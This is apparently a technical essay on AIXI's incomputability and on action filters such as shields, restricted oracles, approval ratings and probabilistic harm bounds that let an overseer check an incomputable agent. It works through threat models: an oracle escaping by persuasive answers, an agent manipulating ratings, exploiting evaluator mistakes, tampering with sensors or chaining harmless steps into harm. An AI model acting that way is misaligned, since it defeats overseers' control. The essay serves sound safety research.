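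So an agent can be incomputable even though a program can refute all its wrong actions, but only if the agent has infinitely many actions. With finitely many actions, a program may still refute some of those that AIXI would not choose, without ever refuting the one that it would. But there must be infinitely many histories for which the program leaves at least one wrong action unrefuted. If there were only finitely many, we could add a table with the right action for each of them, and the combined program would compute AIXI.

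AIXI cannot always give an overseer a proof, checkable by a program, that its action is optimal. If such a proof existed after every history, a program could compute AIXI by searching through all possible proofs until it found one for some action. Since AIXI is incomputable, there are infinitely many histories after which no such proof exists.

A machine with a halting oracle can eliminate any action that is strictly worse than another, but when two actions tie for best, it eliminates neither and so cannot narrow the set to one.

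### Single actions and whole policies

These results are about programs that must work after every history. For any single history, some program does print AIXI's action. If four programs ignore their input and print "forward", "left", "right" and "wait" respectively, one of them is correct for that history. Strictly speaking, then, AIXI's policy is incomputable rather than its next action, because the policy has to give an action for every history.

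Aaronson makes the same point in *The Zombie Misconception of Theoretical Computer Science* about P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The question may be impossible to settle from the standard axioms of set theory, but its answer cannot be uncomputable, because some program simply prints the right answer. Terms such as "uncomputable" apply to functions that take many different inputs.

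The same reasoning covers any finite number of histories, since a program can contain a table of answers. A reader of *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay about whether an elegant algorithm for intelligence would be safe, commented that the phrase "there exists an algorithm" allows you to "magically know any finite amount of data".

If AIXI has a fixed lifetime, its whole policy is a finite table. Suppose there are two actions, two possible percepts and three steps. The policy needs one entry for the first step, two for the second, because the agent may have received either percept, and four for the third, because there are four possible sequences of percepts. With two options at each of these seven decision points, there are $2^7 = 128$ policies.

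For $m$ steps, the number of decision points is

$$D = 1 + |\mathcal{E}| + |\mathcal{E}|^2 + \dots + |\mathcal{E}|^{m-1}$$

and the number of policies is $|\mathcal{A}|^D$.

| Actions | Percepts | Lifetime | Decision points | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 111 | about $7 \times 10^{66}$ |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1,023 | about $9 \times 10^{307}$ |

This count leaves out the agent's own past actions, because the policy already determines them. If an overseer might block an action and substitute another, the table also needs entries for histories that the policy would never produce by itself. In the smallest example, the table then grows from 7 entries to $1 + 4 + 16 = 21$.

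We can't find the right policy because we can approximate the probabilities in AIXI's universal mixture only from below, and we don't know how close any approximation is. The huge number of policies isn't the obstacle. With two actions, two percepts and ten steps, there are only $4^{10}$ possible futures, or about a million. If we had the probabilities, a laptop could work backwards from the last step and fill in all 1,023 entries without listing the policies.

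The program that prints the right table for a lifetime of 3 might be completely different from the one for a lifetime of 10, and no single program prints the right table for every lifetime.

### Knowing that a program exists

One of the 128 possible tables for a lifetime of 3 is AIXI's, but knowing this does not tell us which one. *772*, a 2017 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, suggests finer distinctions for finite problems like this, using questions about strings of up to 1,000 symbols. A problem is "program solvable" if a C program no longer than a set limit answers every case, and "really solvable" if such a program also finishes within a set number of steps. It is "ZFC solvable" if the answer in every case can be proved or refuted from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

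AIXI's table can easily meet the two standards for programs. With two actions and two percepts, the table for a lifetime of 20 has 1,048,575 one-bit entries. It takes up about 131 kilobytes, and a program can look up an entry almost instantly. For a lifetime of 30, the table takes up 128 megabytes, so a much shorter program exists only if the table is regular enough to compress. But even a small table may fail the ZFC standard.

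With Leike and Hutter's special reference machine, for example, AIXI should take $\beta$ after certain histories if a particular program halts, and $\alpha$ if it does not. For one such history, the program searches for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the program never halts, so a program that just prints "$\alpha$" gives the right answer. But a proof in ZFC that this answer is right would also prove that ZFC is consistent, and Gödel showed that ZFC contains no such proof if it is consistent.

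An overseer in this position might have good reasons to trust the answer, since most mathematicians believe ZFC is consistent. Those reasons come from outside the axioms, however, and they help with this history without providing a method for the next one.

### How much a sequence of actions can reveal

A single action carries at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{A}|$ bits, no matter how the agent chose it. If the robot has four actions, each one carries at most 2 bits, enough to answer two yes-or-no questions. But a sequence of $n$ actions can carry up to $n \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|$ bits. A thousand actions by the robot can therefore carry up to 2,000 bits, and this maximum grows without limit as the sequence gets longer.

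How much of this information could be out of reach of a program? The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number that gives the most extreme answer. Imagine choosing a program at random by flipping a coin for each bit. Chaitin's halting probability, $\Omega$, is the probability that the program eventually halts:

$$\Omega = \sum_{p \text{ halts}} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. No program may be the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the sum from exceeding 1. Chaitin's *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* gives the example of a computer on which only three programs halt: 0001, 000001 and 000011. Its halting probability is $1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64 = 3/32$, or 0.00011 in binary. A universal computer has infinitely many halting programs, and the value of $\Omega$ depends on the programming language.

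Like AIXI's mixture, $\Omega$ can be approximated from below. We can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding $2^{-|p|}$ whenever a program $p$ halts. But we cannot tell how many digits of the running total are already final. Chaitin notes that the time needed to get the first $N$ digits right grows faster than any computable function of $N$.

With the first $N$ binary digits of $\Omega$, we could solve the halting problem for every program of up to $N$ bits. We would add up the contributions of halting programs until the total matched those digits. Any program of up to $N$ bits that was still running would never halt, because its contribution of at least $2^{-N}$ would push the total too high. Another comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box* suggests using stored digits of $\Omega$ in this way to decide how long a learning algorithm should run. The digits would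 provide the stopping signal that limit computation lacks, but we would have to obtain them first.

A plain list of answers to the halting problem carries much less information per bit. Suppose that a policy's actions at 1,023 decision points encode which of 1,023 given programs halt. We can work out all of these answers from just 10 bits. *From Philosophy to Program Size* explains that we only need to know how many of the programs halt, which is a number between 0 and 1,023 and so fits into 10 bits. We can then run all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped, at which point we know that the rest never will.

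The digits of $\Omega$ cannot be compressed like this. A program that prints the first $N$ digits must be about $N$ bits long, and according to *The Halting Probability Omega*, the same is true of any other $N$ digits. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its actions follow the digits of $\Omega$. A one-line program can print any single action, but no program can print the whole sequence. Each further action adds about one bit to the shortest program that prints the sequence so far.

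*Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* gives the first 64 digits of $\Omega$ for one particular machine. This required solving the halting problem for all programs of up to 84 bits. That did not make the first 84 digits certain, because many longer programs can together change earlier digits, so the calculation also needed a bound on how much those programs could add.

*Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017) describes Chaitin's theorem that any formal system can determine only finitely many digits of $\Omega$. Robert Solovay constructed a version of $\Omega$ for which ZFC cannot determine even one digit. The first digit of that version is still either 0 or 1, so either a program that prints 0 or a program that prints 1 gives the correct answer.

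What we can prove about the number also depends on how it is described. Barmpalias reports a result by Cristian Calude that every halting probability of a universal machine is also the halting probability of another universal machine for which ZFC can prove no digits beyond an opening row of ones. This applies to the number whose first 64 digits we know. If we were given only the second machine, and did not know that it has the same halting probability, we could not use ZFC to recover those digits.

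AIXI's policy can encode every digit of $\Omega$. On Leike and Hutter's special machine, the policy's action after a given history shows whether the corresponding program halts. To find the first binary digit of $\Omega$, we would look up a program that adds up the contributions to $\Omega$ and halts if the total exceeds 1/2. If it halts, the first digit is 1, and we would next look up the program for 3/4. If it does not, the first digit is 0, and we would look up the program for 1/4. Each lookup gives one more digit. A machine with access to the digits of $\Omega$ can also solve the halting problem, so the two are Turing equivalent (Tadaki, 2009, *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems*).

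To read off many digits this way, we would have to consult the policy after many histories. In Leike and Hutter's construction, one run of the agent answers only one such question. But a single run of AIXI can produce an uncomputable sequence of actions, even without a special reference machine.

Suppose that discounted AIXI always receives the same observation and a reward of 0. If a program could print the resulting sequence of actions, we could use it to build an environment that rewards the agent only once it deviates from the sequence. This leads to the same contradiction as in the proof that AIXI is incomputable, so no program prints the sequence.

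Every finite part of the sequence has a program that prints it, but no fixed limit on length holds for all of these programs, even if each receives the number of actions to print as input. The proof does not show how quickly the programs must lengthen, so AIXI's actions in this run could be far more compressible than the digits of $\Omega$.

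## Checking every candidate action before one is taken

No program can compute AIXI's choice, but a program can examine every action that AIXI might choose. The overseer first fixes a standard, such as the robot's one-metre rule for obstacles, and writes an evaluator for it. At each step, the overseer does the following:

1. Run the evaluator on the history and each action in $\mathcal{A}$.
2. Keep the actions that pass.
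3. Let the agent choose among them.
4. If no action passes, carry out a default, such as switching off the motors.

If the robot's camera shows a box half a metre ahead, the evaluator rejects "forward" and passes "left", "right" and "wait". AIXI then chooses among three actions instead of four.

Researchers in ordinary reinforcement learning call this kind of filter a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. A shield in front of the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while a shield behind the agent replaces its chosen action only if that action is unsafe. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that evaluates every action possible at the next decision while the agent is still carrying out its current task.

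Some agents choose actions at random, with a probability for each. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines a shielded version of such an agent, which sets the probability of every rejected action to zero and rescales the rest. If a robot would go forward, left, right or wait with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, rejecting "forward" changes the other three to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If no actions are left, a default policy takes over.

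A shield in front of AIXI restricts each maximum in the expectimax formula to the actions that pass. A shield behind AIXI leaves the formula unchanged and becomes part of the environment. If AIXI chooses "forward" near a box and the shield makes the robot wait, AIXI learns that "forward" has the same effect as "wait" in such places. Because the shield is a program, AIXI's class of environments already includes ones with the shield built in.

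### What the filter guarantees

Let $C(h, a)$ be 1 if the evaluator passes action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 if it rejects it. Suppose that

- the evaluator halts for every history and every action,
- whenever $C(h, a) = 1$, the action meets the standard, and
- the default always meets the standard.

Then every action that the robot carries out meets the standard, whatever the agent does. To prove this, take any step, with any history $h$. There are finitely many actions and the evaluator halts on each, so the overseer gets a complete list of those that pass. If the list contains any actions, the agent picks one of them, which meets the standard. If the list is empty, the overseer carries out the default, which also meets it.

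The proof holds however the agent chooses its actions, whether the agent is AIXI, a coin, or a machine with a halting oracle. If at least two actions keep passing, the sequence of actions may be incomputable, but each action in it still meets the standard. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly argue that a shield's guarantee largely doesn't depend on the inner workings of the learning algorithm, which may be complex.

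The second condition requires the evaluator to reject every bad action, since passing one breaks the guarantee. It still allows the evaluator to reject good actions, which only makes the agent less useful, so an evaluator that rejects everything satisfies it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference, meaning the shield forbids an action only if that action could endanger safe behaviour.

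The first condition is easy to meet. If an evaluator might run forever, the overseer can stop it after one second and reject any action it hasn't passed by then. The evaluator then always halts and still passes only actions that meet the standard, although it rejects some that it would have passed with more time.

The default is a harder problem. If an evaluator that makes no mistakes rejects every action in $\mathcal{A}$, none of them meets the standard, so the default has to come from outside $\mathcal{A}$. Cutting the power may work for a warehouse robot, but not for an aircraft. Another option is to hand control to a person. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that does this without an outside evaluator. The agent has a universal prior like AIXI's and lets a trusted mentor act when its own uncertainty indicates that optimising is risky. The paper proves that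 the agent's own optimising policy never triggers any given simple event before a mentor has done so, but leaves computable approximations of the agent to future work.

Checking every candidate action guarantees only that the action taken meets the evaluator's standard. If harm arises only from several actions together, the evaluator will miss it unless the standard accounts for the later actions too.

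### A list approved in advance

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose doing all the checking before anyone asks a question. Their oracle is an AI that can act only by giving answers, not a halting oracle. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest reward for escaping its confinement, and that at least one possible output would lead to its escape, perhaps by persuading whoever reads it. Under these assumptions, the oracle will produce such an output if it can.

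Their low-bandwidth oracle can therefore choose only from a list $L$ of answers that its designers consider safe. At the extreme, $L$ contains just "yes" and "no". For longer answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that. People check these answers once, without knowing the later history. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the list is safe without proving it, so it follows only that the oracle cannot give the answer it would have preferred.

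A short list can still be useful. If $L$ contains the companies on a stock exchange and the question is which share will do best next week, the designers can reward answer $o$ with

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

where $r(o)$ is the company's rank at the end of the week. The best company earns the oracle 1 and the worst earns it 0. But the answer may also affect the result, because investors who read it might buy the share. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which publishing the answer does not change which answer is best.

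They also require that the oracle care only about the reward for its current answer. An oracle that cares about later rewards might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together. AIXI with a lifetime of many steps does not meet this requirement.

Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers trust all 32 possible 5-bit messages, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. The reader would then see one of $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ combinations, which nobody has approved. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the designers can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

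### Ratings from an overseer

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano proposes an agent that uses a rating instead of the list. For each possible action, the agent predicts how highly a human overseer would rate it, from 0 to 1, after a few hours of thought. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer usually doesn't rate anything, so the check is the agent's own prediction of what a person would conclude. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* points out that a formal version needs formal definitions of the overseer and of what they would think "upon reflection".

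The way the overseer assigns ratings affects which risks the agent takes. Suppose the agent can cross a bridge or turn back. It thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing if it crosses, and that the overseer knows whether it would. If the overseer gives 1 to the action that is actually better and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.995 to turning back, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but turning back has a higher one, so the agent turns back.

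Arbital compares AIXI with an approval-directed agent that learns from ratings the overseer sometimes types in. Either agent, if clever enough, would work out that the numbers are whatever the overseer types. AIXI chooses actions for their effect on later rewards, so it has a reason to influence the overseer. Arbital argues, but does not prove, that the approval-directed agent would make no effort to manipulate the ratings, because it only picks the current action with the highest predicted rating. Arbital lists as an open problem whether an intelligent agent of this kind would develop goals internally.

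### Bounds on the probability of harm

A list and a rating both depend on human judgement about each action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates an upper limit on the probability that an action leads to harm. The calculation uses a set of theories about the world, one of which is true, but we don't know which. If we act on the highest probability of harm that any of the theories gives, we never underestimate the danger, because the true theory cannot give a higher one.

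Taken literally, this would let any far-fetched theory veto any action, so the evaluator consults only theories that remain plausible given the data. It ranks the theories by their current probability, $p_1 \geq p_2 \geq \dots$, and keeps theory $n$ if

$$p_n \geq \alpha \, (p_1 + \dots + p_n)$$

for some small number $\alpha$. Suppose four theories have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The evaluator keeps the first two. It drops the third because 0.08 is less than 0.1 × 0.98, and it drops the fourth as well. If the first theory puts the risk of harm from "forward" at 0.001 and the second puts it at 0.1, the bound is 0.1. An evaluator that rejects risks above 0.05 would reject this action. If the last two theories see no risk at all, an evaluator that averages over all four would get 0.03 and pass it.

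Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the bound is correct for every action at every step. The proof uses the fact that, although misleading data can lower the true theory's probability, the chance that it ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. For example, if the true theory starts at 1/100 and $\delta$ is 1/20, its probability stays above 1/2,000 forever with probability at least 95 per cent. In that case, an evaluator with $\alpha$ below 1/2,000 never drops the true theory, so the highest estimate among the theories it keeps is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

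They also prove a simpler bound for independent samples from a fixed distribution. The true theory eventually becomes the most probable, so it is enough to check the theory whose probability times predicted harm is highest. But the theorem does not specify how much data this takes, and the data an agent collects through its own actions are not independent samples.

In one of their examples, a theory predicts the agent's actions as well as their results. This would not work with AIXI, because no computable theory can predict its actions exactly, so a list of computable theories would leave out the true one. Each theory can instead predict only percepts, given the actions, as the environments in AIXI's mixture do. The theorem still holds, because evidence about percepts is equally unlikely to be misleading whichever action the agent takes. If the list of theories is finite and each is computable,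 an ordinary program can calculate the bound even though the agent is incomputable.

Bengio and colleagues tested their evaluators on a simulated machine with ten buttons. A hidden row of ten zeros and ones determines the average reward of each button, and the machine explodes if a reward exceeds a limit. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and ends early if the machine explodes or the evaluator rejects all ten buttons. Over 10,000 episodes, an evaluator with $\alpha$ close to 1 rarely rejected a button and allowed frequent explosions. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the evaluator rejected almost every button, which led to few explosions but also little reward.

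The theorem applies only near the cautious end of that range. The 1,024 possible hidden rows are equally likely at first, so a guarantee that holds with 95 per cent probability requires $\alpha$ to be below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005. In AIXI's mixture, the true environment may start with a weight of $2^{-1000}$, so $\alpha$ would have to be smaller still, and the evaluator would consult a vast number of alarming theories. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems.

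Even if each action's risk is estimated perfectly, the total risk can become high over many actions. In the experiment, one evaluator knew the true theory and allowed risks of up to 0.1 per action, and the machine still exploded often. If an agent takes 25 actions with a risk of 0.1 each, the chance of an explosion is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93 per cent.

Records of harm can be wrong too. While the sensors work, a theory about when harm occurs predicts the same data as a theory about when the sensors record harm, so no amount of that data can show which is correct. The evaluator can handle this by keeping both theories, and with a small enough $\alpha$ it probably will keep both until the recording first fails. If the true theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the evaluator can block the first attempt to tamper.

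*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design, in which a trained predictor estimates how much more likely harm is if the system answers than if it abstains, which is the default. The system withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds exceeds a threshold. For example, if the probability of harm is 1 per cent with abstention and 2 per cent with the answer, the odds roughly double and the log-odds rise by about 0.7. The comparison is useful when abstaining could also cause harm, as it may after a medical question. The estimate reflects what the data support, which may differ from the truth, so the guarantee does not cover a hazard that nobody could have inferred from the data.

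### The cost of checking everything

A finite set can still be far too large to check. A message of 1,000 bits is about 125 characters of plain text, and there are $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, such messages. The table assumes an evaluator that checks a thousand candidates per second and wrongly passes one in a million.

| Output at each step | Candidates | Time to check all | Expected number wrongly passed |
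|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten buttons | 10 | 0.01 seconds | 0.00001 |
| 20-bit message | about $10^6$ | 17 minutes | about 1 |
| 40-bit message | about $10^{12}$ | 35 years | about 1 million |
| 1,000-bit message | about $10^{301}$ | about $10^{290}$ years | about $10^{295}$ |

Faster computers would not help with the last row. The overseer can avoid checking every message, though, by putting the shield behind the agent. The agent proposes one message, the evaluator checks only that message, and the overseer uses the default if it fails. This takes one check per step, however many messages are possible, and the guarantee still holds. However, the overseer no longer knows in advance whether any acceptable message exists.

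Checking only the proposed message does not solve the problem shown in the last column of the table, because the agent could propose any of the $10^{295}$ messages that the evaluator would wrongly pass.

### When the agent picks the errors

An error rate of one in a million may be unsafe even if messages are drawn at random, which is the case we imagine when the rate sounds safe. If only one message in a billion is acceptable, about a thousand bad messages pass the check for every good one.

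Among the messages that pass the evaluator, AIXI sends the one with the highest expected reward, not a random one. Suppose some forbidden message would earn more than any acceptable one, perhaps by persuading the reader to hand over control of the reward. If the evaluator wrongly passes that message, AIXI will send a forbidden message, however many others the evaluator judges correctly. AIXI is also well placed to find such a mistake, because its beliefs include environments that contain this evaluator with all its errors.

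This is a danger only if breaking the standard sometimes earns the agent extra reward. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to prefer the actions that the evaluator wrongly passed.

With ten buttons, the overseer can limit the danger without knowing what the agent wants. If each verdict has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is at most the sum of those chances, or one in 100,000. This limit, called the union bound, holds even if the errors are related. Whichever button the agent picks, the chance that the evaluator has wrongly passed it is also at most one in 100,000. For 1,000-bit messages, the same sum is about $10^{295}$, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

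But the number of possible histories has no limit. After 100,000 steps, the union bound for the ten buttons has risen to 1. Whether the overseer can prevent this depends on where the errors come from. If they come from randomness in the evaluator's simulations, the evaluator can run enough extra simulations at each step to halve the chance of an error. The total over all steps then never exceeds twice the chance at the first step. If the errors come from a fixed flaw, such as misreading the camera in low sun, more simulation doesn't help, and the agent may steer towards histories where the flaw matters.

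The harm bound of Bengio and colleagues avoids the sum because its guarantee depends on a single event, that the true theory keeps enough probability. If it does, the bounds for all actions at all steps are correct together, and an agent can search through $10^{301}$ messages without finding one whose risk exceeds its bound. The guarantee requires the evaluator to calculate the probabilities exactly. A neural network would only approximate them, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the approximation.

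Several of the designs try to remove the agent's reason to look for errors. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only on rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. When people read the answer, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of 0, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. The oracle can give long answers, but it predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In their experiment, publishing a forecast of a company's profit changed that profit, and a forecast of 6 could lead to a profit of 7.8.

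Arbital acknowledges that an overseer may rate some actions highly only because the overseer does not understand them, and that an agent might find and take these actions. It proposes making the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that the agent would search for such actions only if the overseer approved of the search.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues consider errors that the predictor might make in order to cause harm. They argue that serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, and that training which never rewards the consequences of a prediction does not tend to produce them. They prove that predictors with such errors are improbable, given assumptions about how rare these predictors are and how training proceeds. The result does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and an optimising agent that submits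 its actions to the predictor could still search for those.

### When the evaluator could replace the agent

If an evaluator could score each action by how good its results would be for the overseer, then with ten buttons the overseer could score all ten and press the best one without an agent. If the score were AIXI's own measure of value, no program could always rank the actions correctly, because a correct ranking would show whether a given action is optimal, which is incomputable in general.

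An evaluator that only rejects actions does not have this problem. A robot that chose at random among the actions that pass would satisfy the one-metre standard but deliver very few parcels. The evaluator can rule out "forward" as unacceptable, but the robot still needs the agent's knowledge that "left" leads to the shelf. The stricter the standard, the less the agent contributes, down to nothing if only one action ever passes.

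An overseer who can reject actions that fall below a standard can also rank them if the standard is adjustable. The overseer asks whether an action is worth at least 0.5, then at least 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten answers locate the action's value to within about a thousandth, and repeating this for every action ranks them all. A filter therefore leaves work for the agent only if its standard is fixed or concerns something other than value, such as harm. An evaluator that ranked the robot's actions by risk might put "wait" first at every step, and if the overseer followed this ranking, the robot would be safe but would never move.

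The objection applies directly to approval-directed agents, because their ratings do rank actions by value. Arbital grants that the weaker of the agent and the overseer limits how good the agent's decisions can be. In chess, the agent would play moves that look good to the overseer, even if a better player would see that they lose. Using an agent still has an advantage over having the overseer do the work, because the ratings are hypothetical. One person can oversee many agents while doing something else, and each agent can predict what that person would conclude with more time, better computers or many assistants. The overseer could also rate billions of small internal decisions instead of the final move, which might make the whole system much better at chess than the overseer.

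The objection also loses force when there are too many actions to score. An overseer might be able to judge any single message reliably and still have no way to find a good one among $10^{301}$. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, because a program can check a formal proof line by line, without error, even if finding it took centuries. The program would need to check only the proof AIXI proposed, and a valid proof would establish its theorem however AIXI had found it. But most theorems have many valid proofs, and the program would not test how else the text might affect a person who read it.

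## Judging what an action leads to

Suppose a door must stay shut, and a robot can press the ten digit keys on the door's keypad. The door opens when the last four digits pressed match the code. No key press is harmful on its own, so the robot can open the door even if each press is checked separately and passes. It doesn't need to know the code or guess it by luck, because a suitable sequence of 10,003 presses contains all 10,000 four-digit codes.

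An evaluator without memory judges each key press alone, so it must treat 1 the same after 4, 0, 7 as after 9, 9, 9. It can keep the door shut only by permanently banning one of the code's four digits. Banning 7 leaves $9^4 = 6{,}561$ of the 10,000 four-digit sequences, so 3,439 are lost to stop one. An evaluator that reads the history can block just that one sequence by rejecting 1 only when it comes right after 4, 0, 7. To do this, it needs to store only how many digits of the code the latest presses match.

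If harm can become unavoidable before anyone can see it, the evaluator has to know what can follow an action as well as the history. Suppose the lock has a fault and opens one second after the third correct digit, whatever the robot presses next. The evaluator then has to reject 7 after 4 and 0, while the door is still shut and the code is incomplete. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to slow down long before any sensor could detect a fall.

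### Three questions about the future

An evaluator that looks ahead could ask any of three questions about a candidate action:

- Can any continuation cause harm?
- Can some continuation always avoid harm?
- Will AIXI's own continuation cause harm?

After the robot presses 4 on the lock without the fault, harm is possible because it might press 0, 7 and 1 next. Harm is also avoidable because the robot could press 9 forever. AIXI's actual choice depends on its beliefs and on where its rewards come from, and only working out that choice requires computing AIXI.

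A standard that rejects every action after which harm is possible would be useless at the keypad, because the code could follow any press and the evaluator would reject all ten keys. But it would be the right standard for an overseer who is about to lose control, for example by leaving the robot unsupervised overnight. An overseer who will check every later press needs to reject an action only if it would leave no sure way to avoid harm.

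Answering one of these questions can also settle another. If no continuation causes harm, AIXI's won't, and if the environment is deterministic and every continuation causes harm, AIXI's will. An overseer has to predict what AIXI will do only if neither case holds and the overseer will be unable to step in later.

### Finding the states from which harm is avoidable

In a known environment with finitely many states, a program can work out exactly where harm is still avoidable. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, such as the car's speed and its distance from the cliff. The program starts with the set $W_0$ of all states in which no harm has occurred, and then shrinks it:

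$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some } a \in \mathcal{A} \text{ leads only to states in } W_k \,\}$$

"Leads only to" covers every response the environment might give. Each round removes the states in which no action is sure to stay inside the current set. The program stops when a round removes nothing, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many states.

Suppose the car's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per step. At each step the agent accelerates, holds or brakes, which changes the speed by +1, 0 or −1 within those limits. The car then moves forward at its new speed, and goes over the edge if it moves further than the distance left. The table covers the last five metres, since from further away the car can stop from any speed.

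| Speed | 0 m left | 1 m left | 2 m left | 3 m left | 4 m left | 5 m left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | round 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | safe | safe | safe |

Round 1 removes the three states in which even braking sends the car over the edge at once. Round 2 removes the state with speed 3 and 2 metres left, because braking there takes the car to the edge at speed 2, a state already removed in round 1. Round 3 removes nothing, and 20 of the 24 states remain.

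The filter passes an action only if that action is certain to lead to one of the remaining states. At speed 2 with 4 metres left, accelerating would bring the car to speed 3 with 1 metre left, where none of the three actions could save it, so the filter rejects accelerating. An evaluator that rejects only actions that take the car over the edge would pass it, because the car would still be on the road.

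Every remaining state has at least one action that passes, and every action that passes leads to another remaining state. By induction, a car that starts in a remaining state never goes over the edge. Like the single-step filter, this one works against every policy, including AIXI's, but it needs no default because at least one action always passes.

Alshiekh and colleagues build shields by treating the environment as an opponent in a game. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) likewise defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy for staying in safe states whatever the environment does.

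One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. Each valve setting has to last at least three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill a tank that holds 94. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. The agent learns which of the permitted settings uses the least energy. The game has 602 states.

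Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that such a shield meets their requirement of minimum interference. It rejects an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, there would be a non-zero probability of harm after that action, whatever the agent did later.

The guarantee holds only if the model, which may be coarse, includes everything the real environment can do. If a pipe bursts and 5 litres flow into the tank each second, the model no longer covers the tank's behaviour. The construction counts such cases as wins for the agent, so from then on the shield accepts any action. An overseer therefore needs to know a good deal about the environment but nothing about the agent.

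The model is easiest to obtain in simulation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates one from the code of a grid world, then computes the shield once, before training starts. In one test world the agent has to cross slippery ground without touching lava, and in another it has to escape a pursuer. The tool computes the shield for the pursuer's worst possible moves, so the agent can learn its task without also having to learn by trial and error how not to get caught. A warehouse has no source code, so somebody has to write the model and make sure it leaves nothing out.

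### Consequences that no program can work out

Elimination can fail if the environment has infinitely many states. Suppose the warehouse robot can press a button that starts a computer with unlimited memory. The computer searches for an odd perfect number, which is an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. If it finds one, it drops a heavy load on the floor below. Nobody knows whether odd perfect numbers exist, so nobody knows whether pressing the button would lead to the load being dropped.

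Suppose the agent is as simple as possible and just presses the button once, then waits forever. Anyone can predict all its actions, but nobody currently knows whether they cause harm. If the computer could run any program in place of this search, an evaluator that always gave the right answer would solve the halting problem. "Harm never occurs" is then a $\Pi_1$ statement, and no program can decide all such statements. The difficulty lies entirely in the environment, so it would remain if a computable agent replaced AIXI.

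With limited memory, the computer has finitely many states, so elimination works in principle. But one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ states, or about $10^{2466}$.

A time limit also makes the question decidable. The evaluator can simulate a thousand steps to find out whether the load will fall within that time. It can simulate all $4^{20}$ sequences of actions, about a trillion, to find out whether any of the robot's choices could cause harm within 20 steps. But these checks miss any harm that comes after the limit, such as the load falling on step 1,001. Giving AIXI a fixed lifetime doesn't help, because that limits how long AIXI counts rewards, not how long the consequences of its actions last.

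The evaluator can also reject the button, because it cannot show that pressing it is harmless. Pressing it may be harmless, but the robot can deliver parcels without doing so. As with any filter, rejecting some harmless actions does not break the guarantee.

### Safe continuations without end

Finite action sets make a large difference when judging whether harm can be avoided forever. Suppose the environment is known, computable and deterministic, and a program can recognise harm when it occurs. The finite action sequences that have caused no harm so far form a tree, in which each sequence branches into the safe sequences that extend it by one action. An infinite path through this tree is a way to keep acting forever without causing harm.

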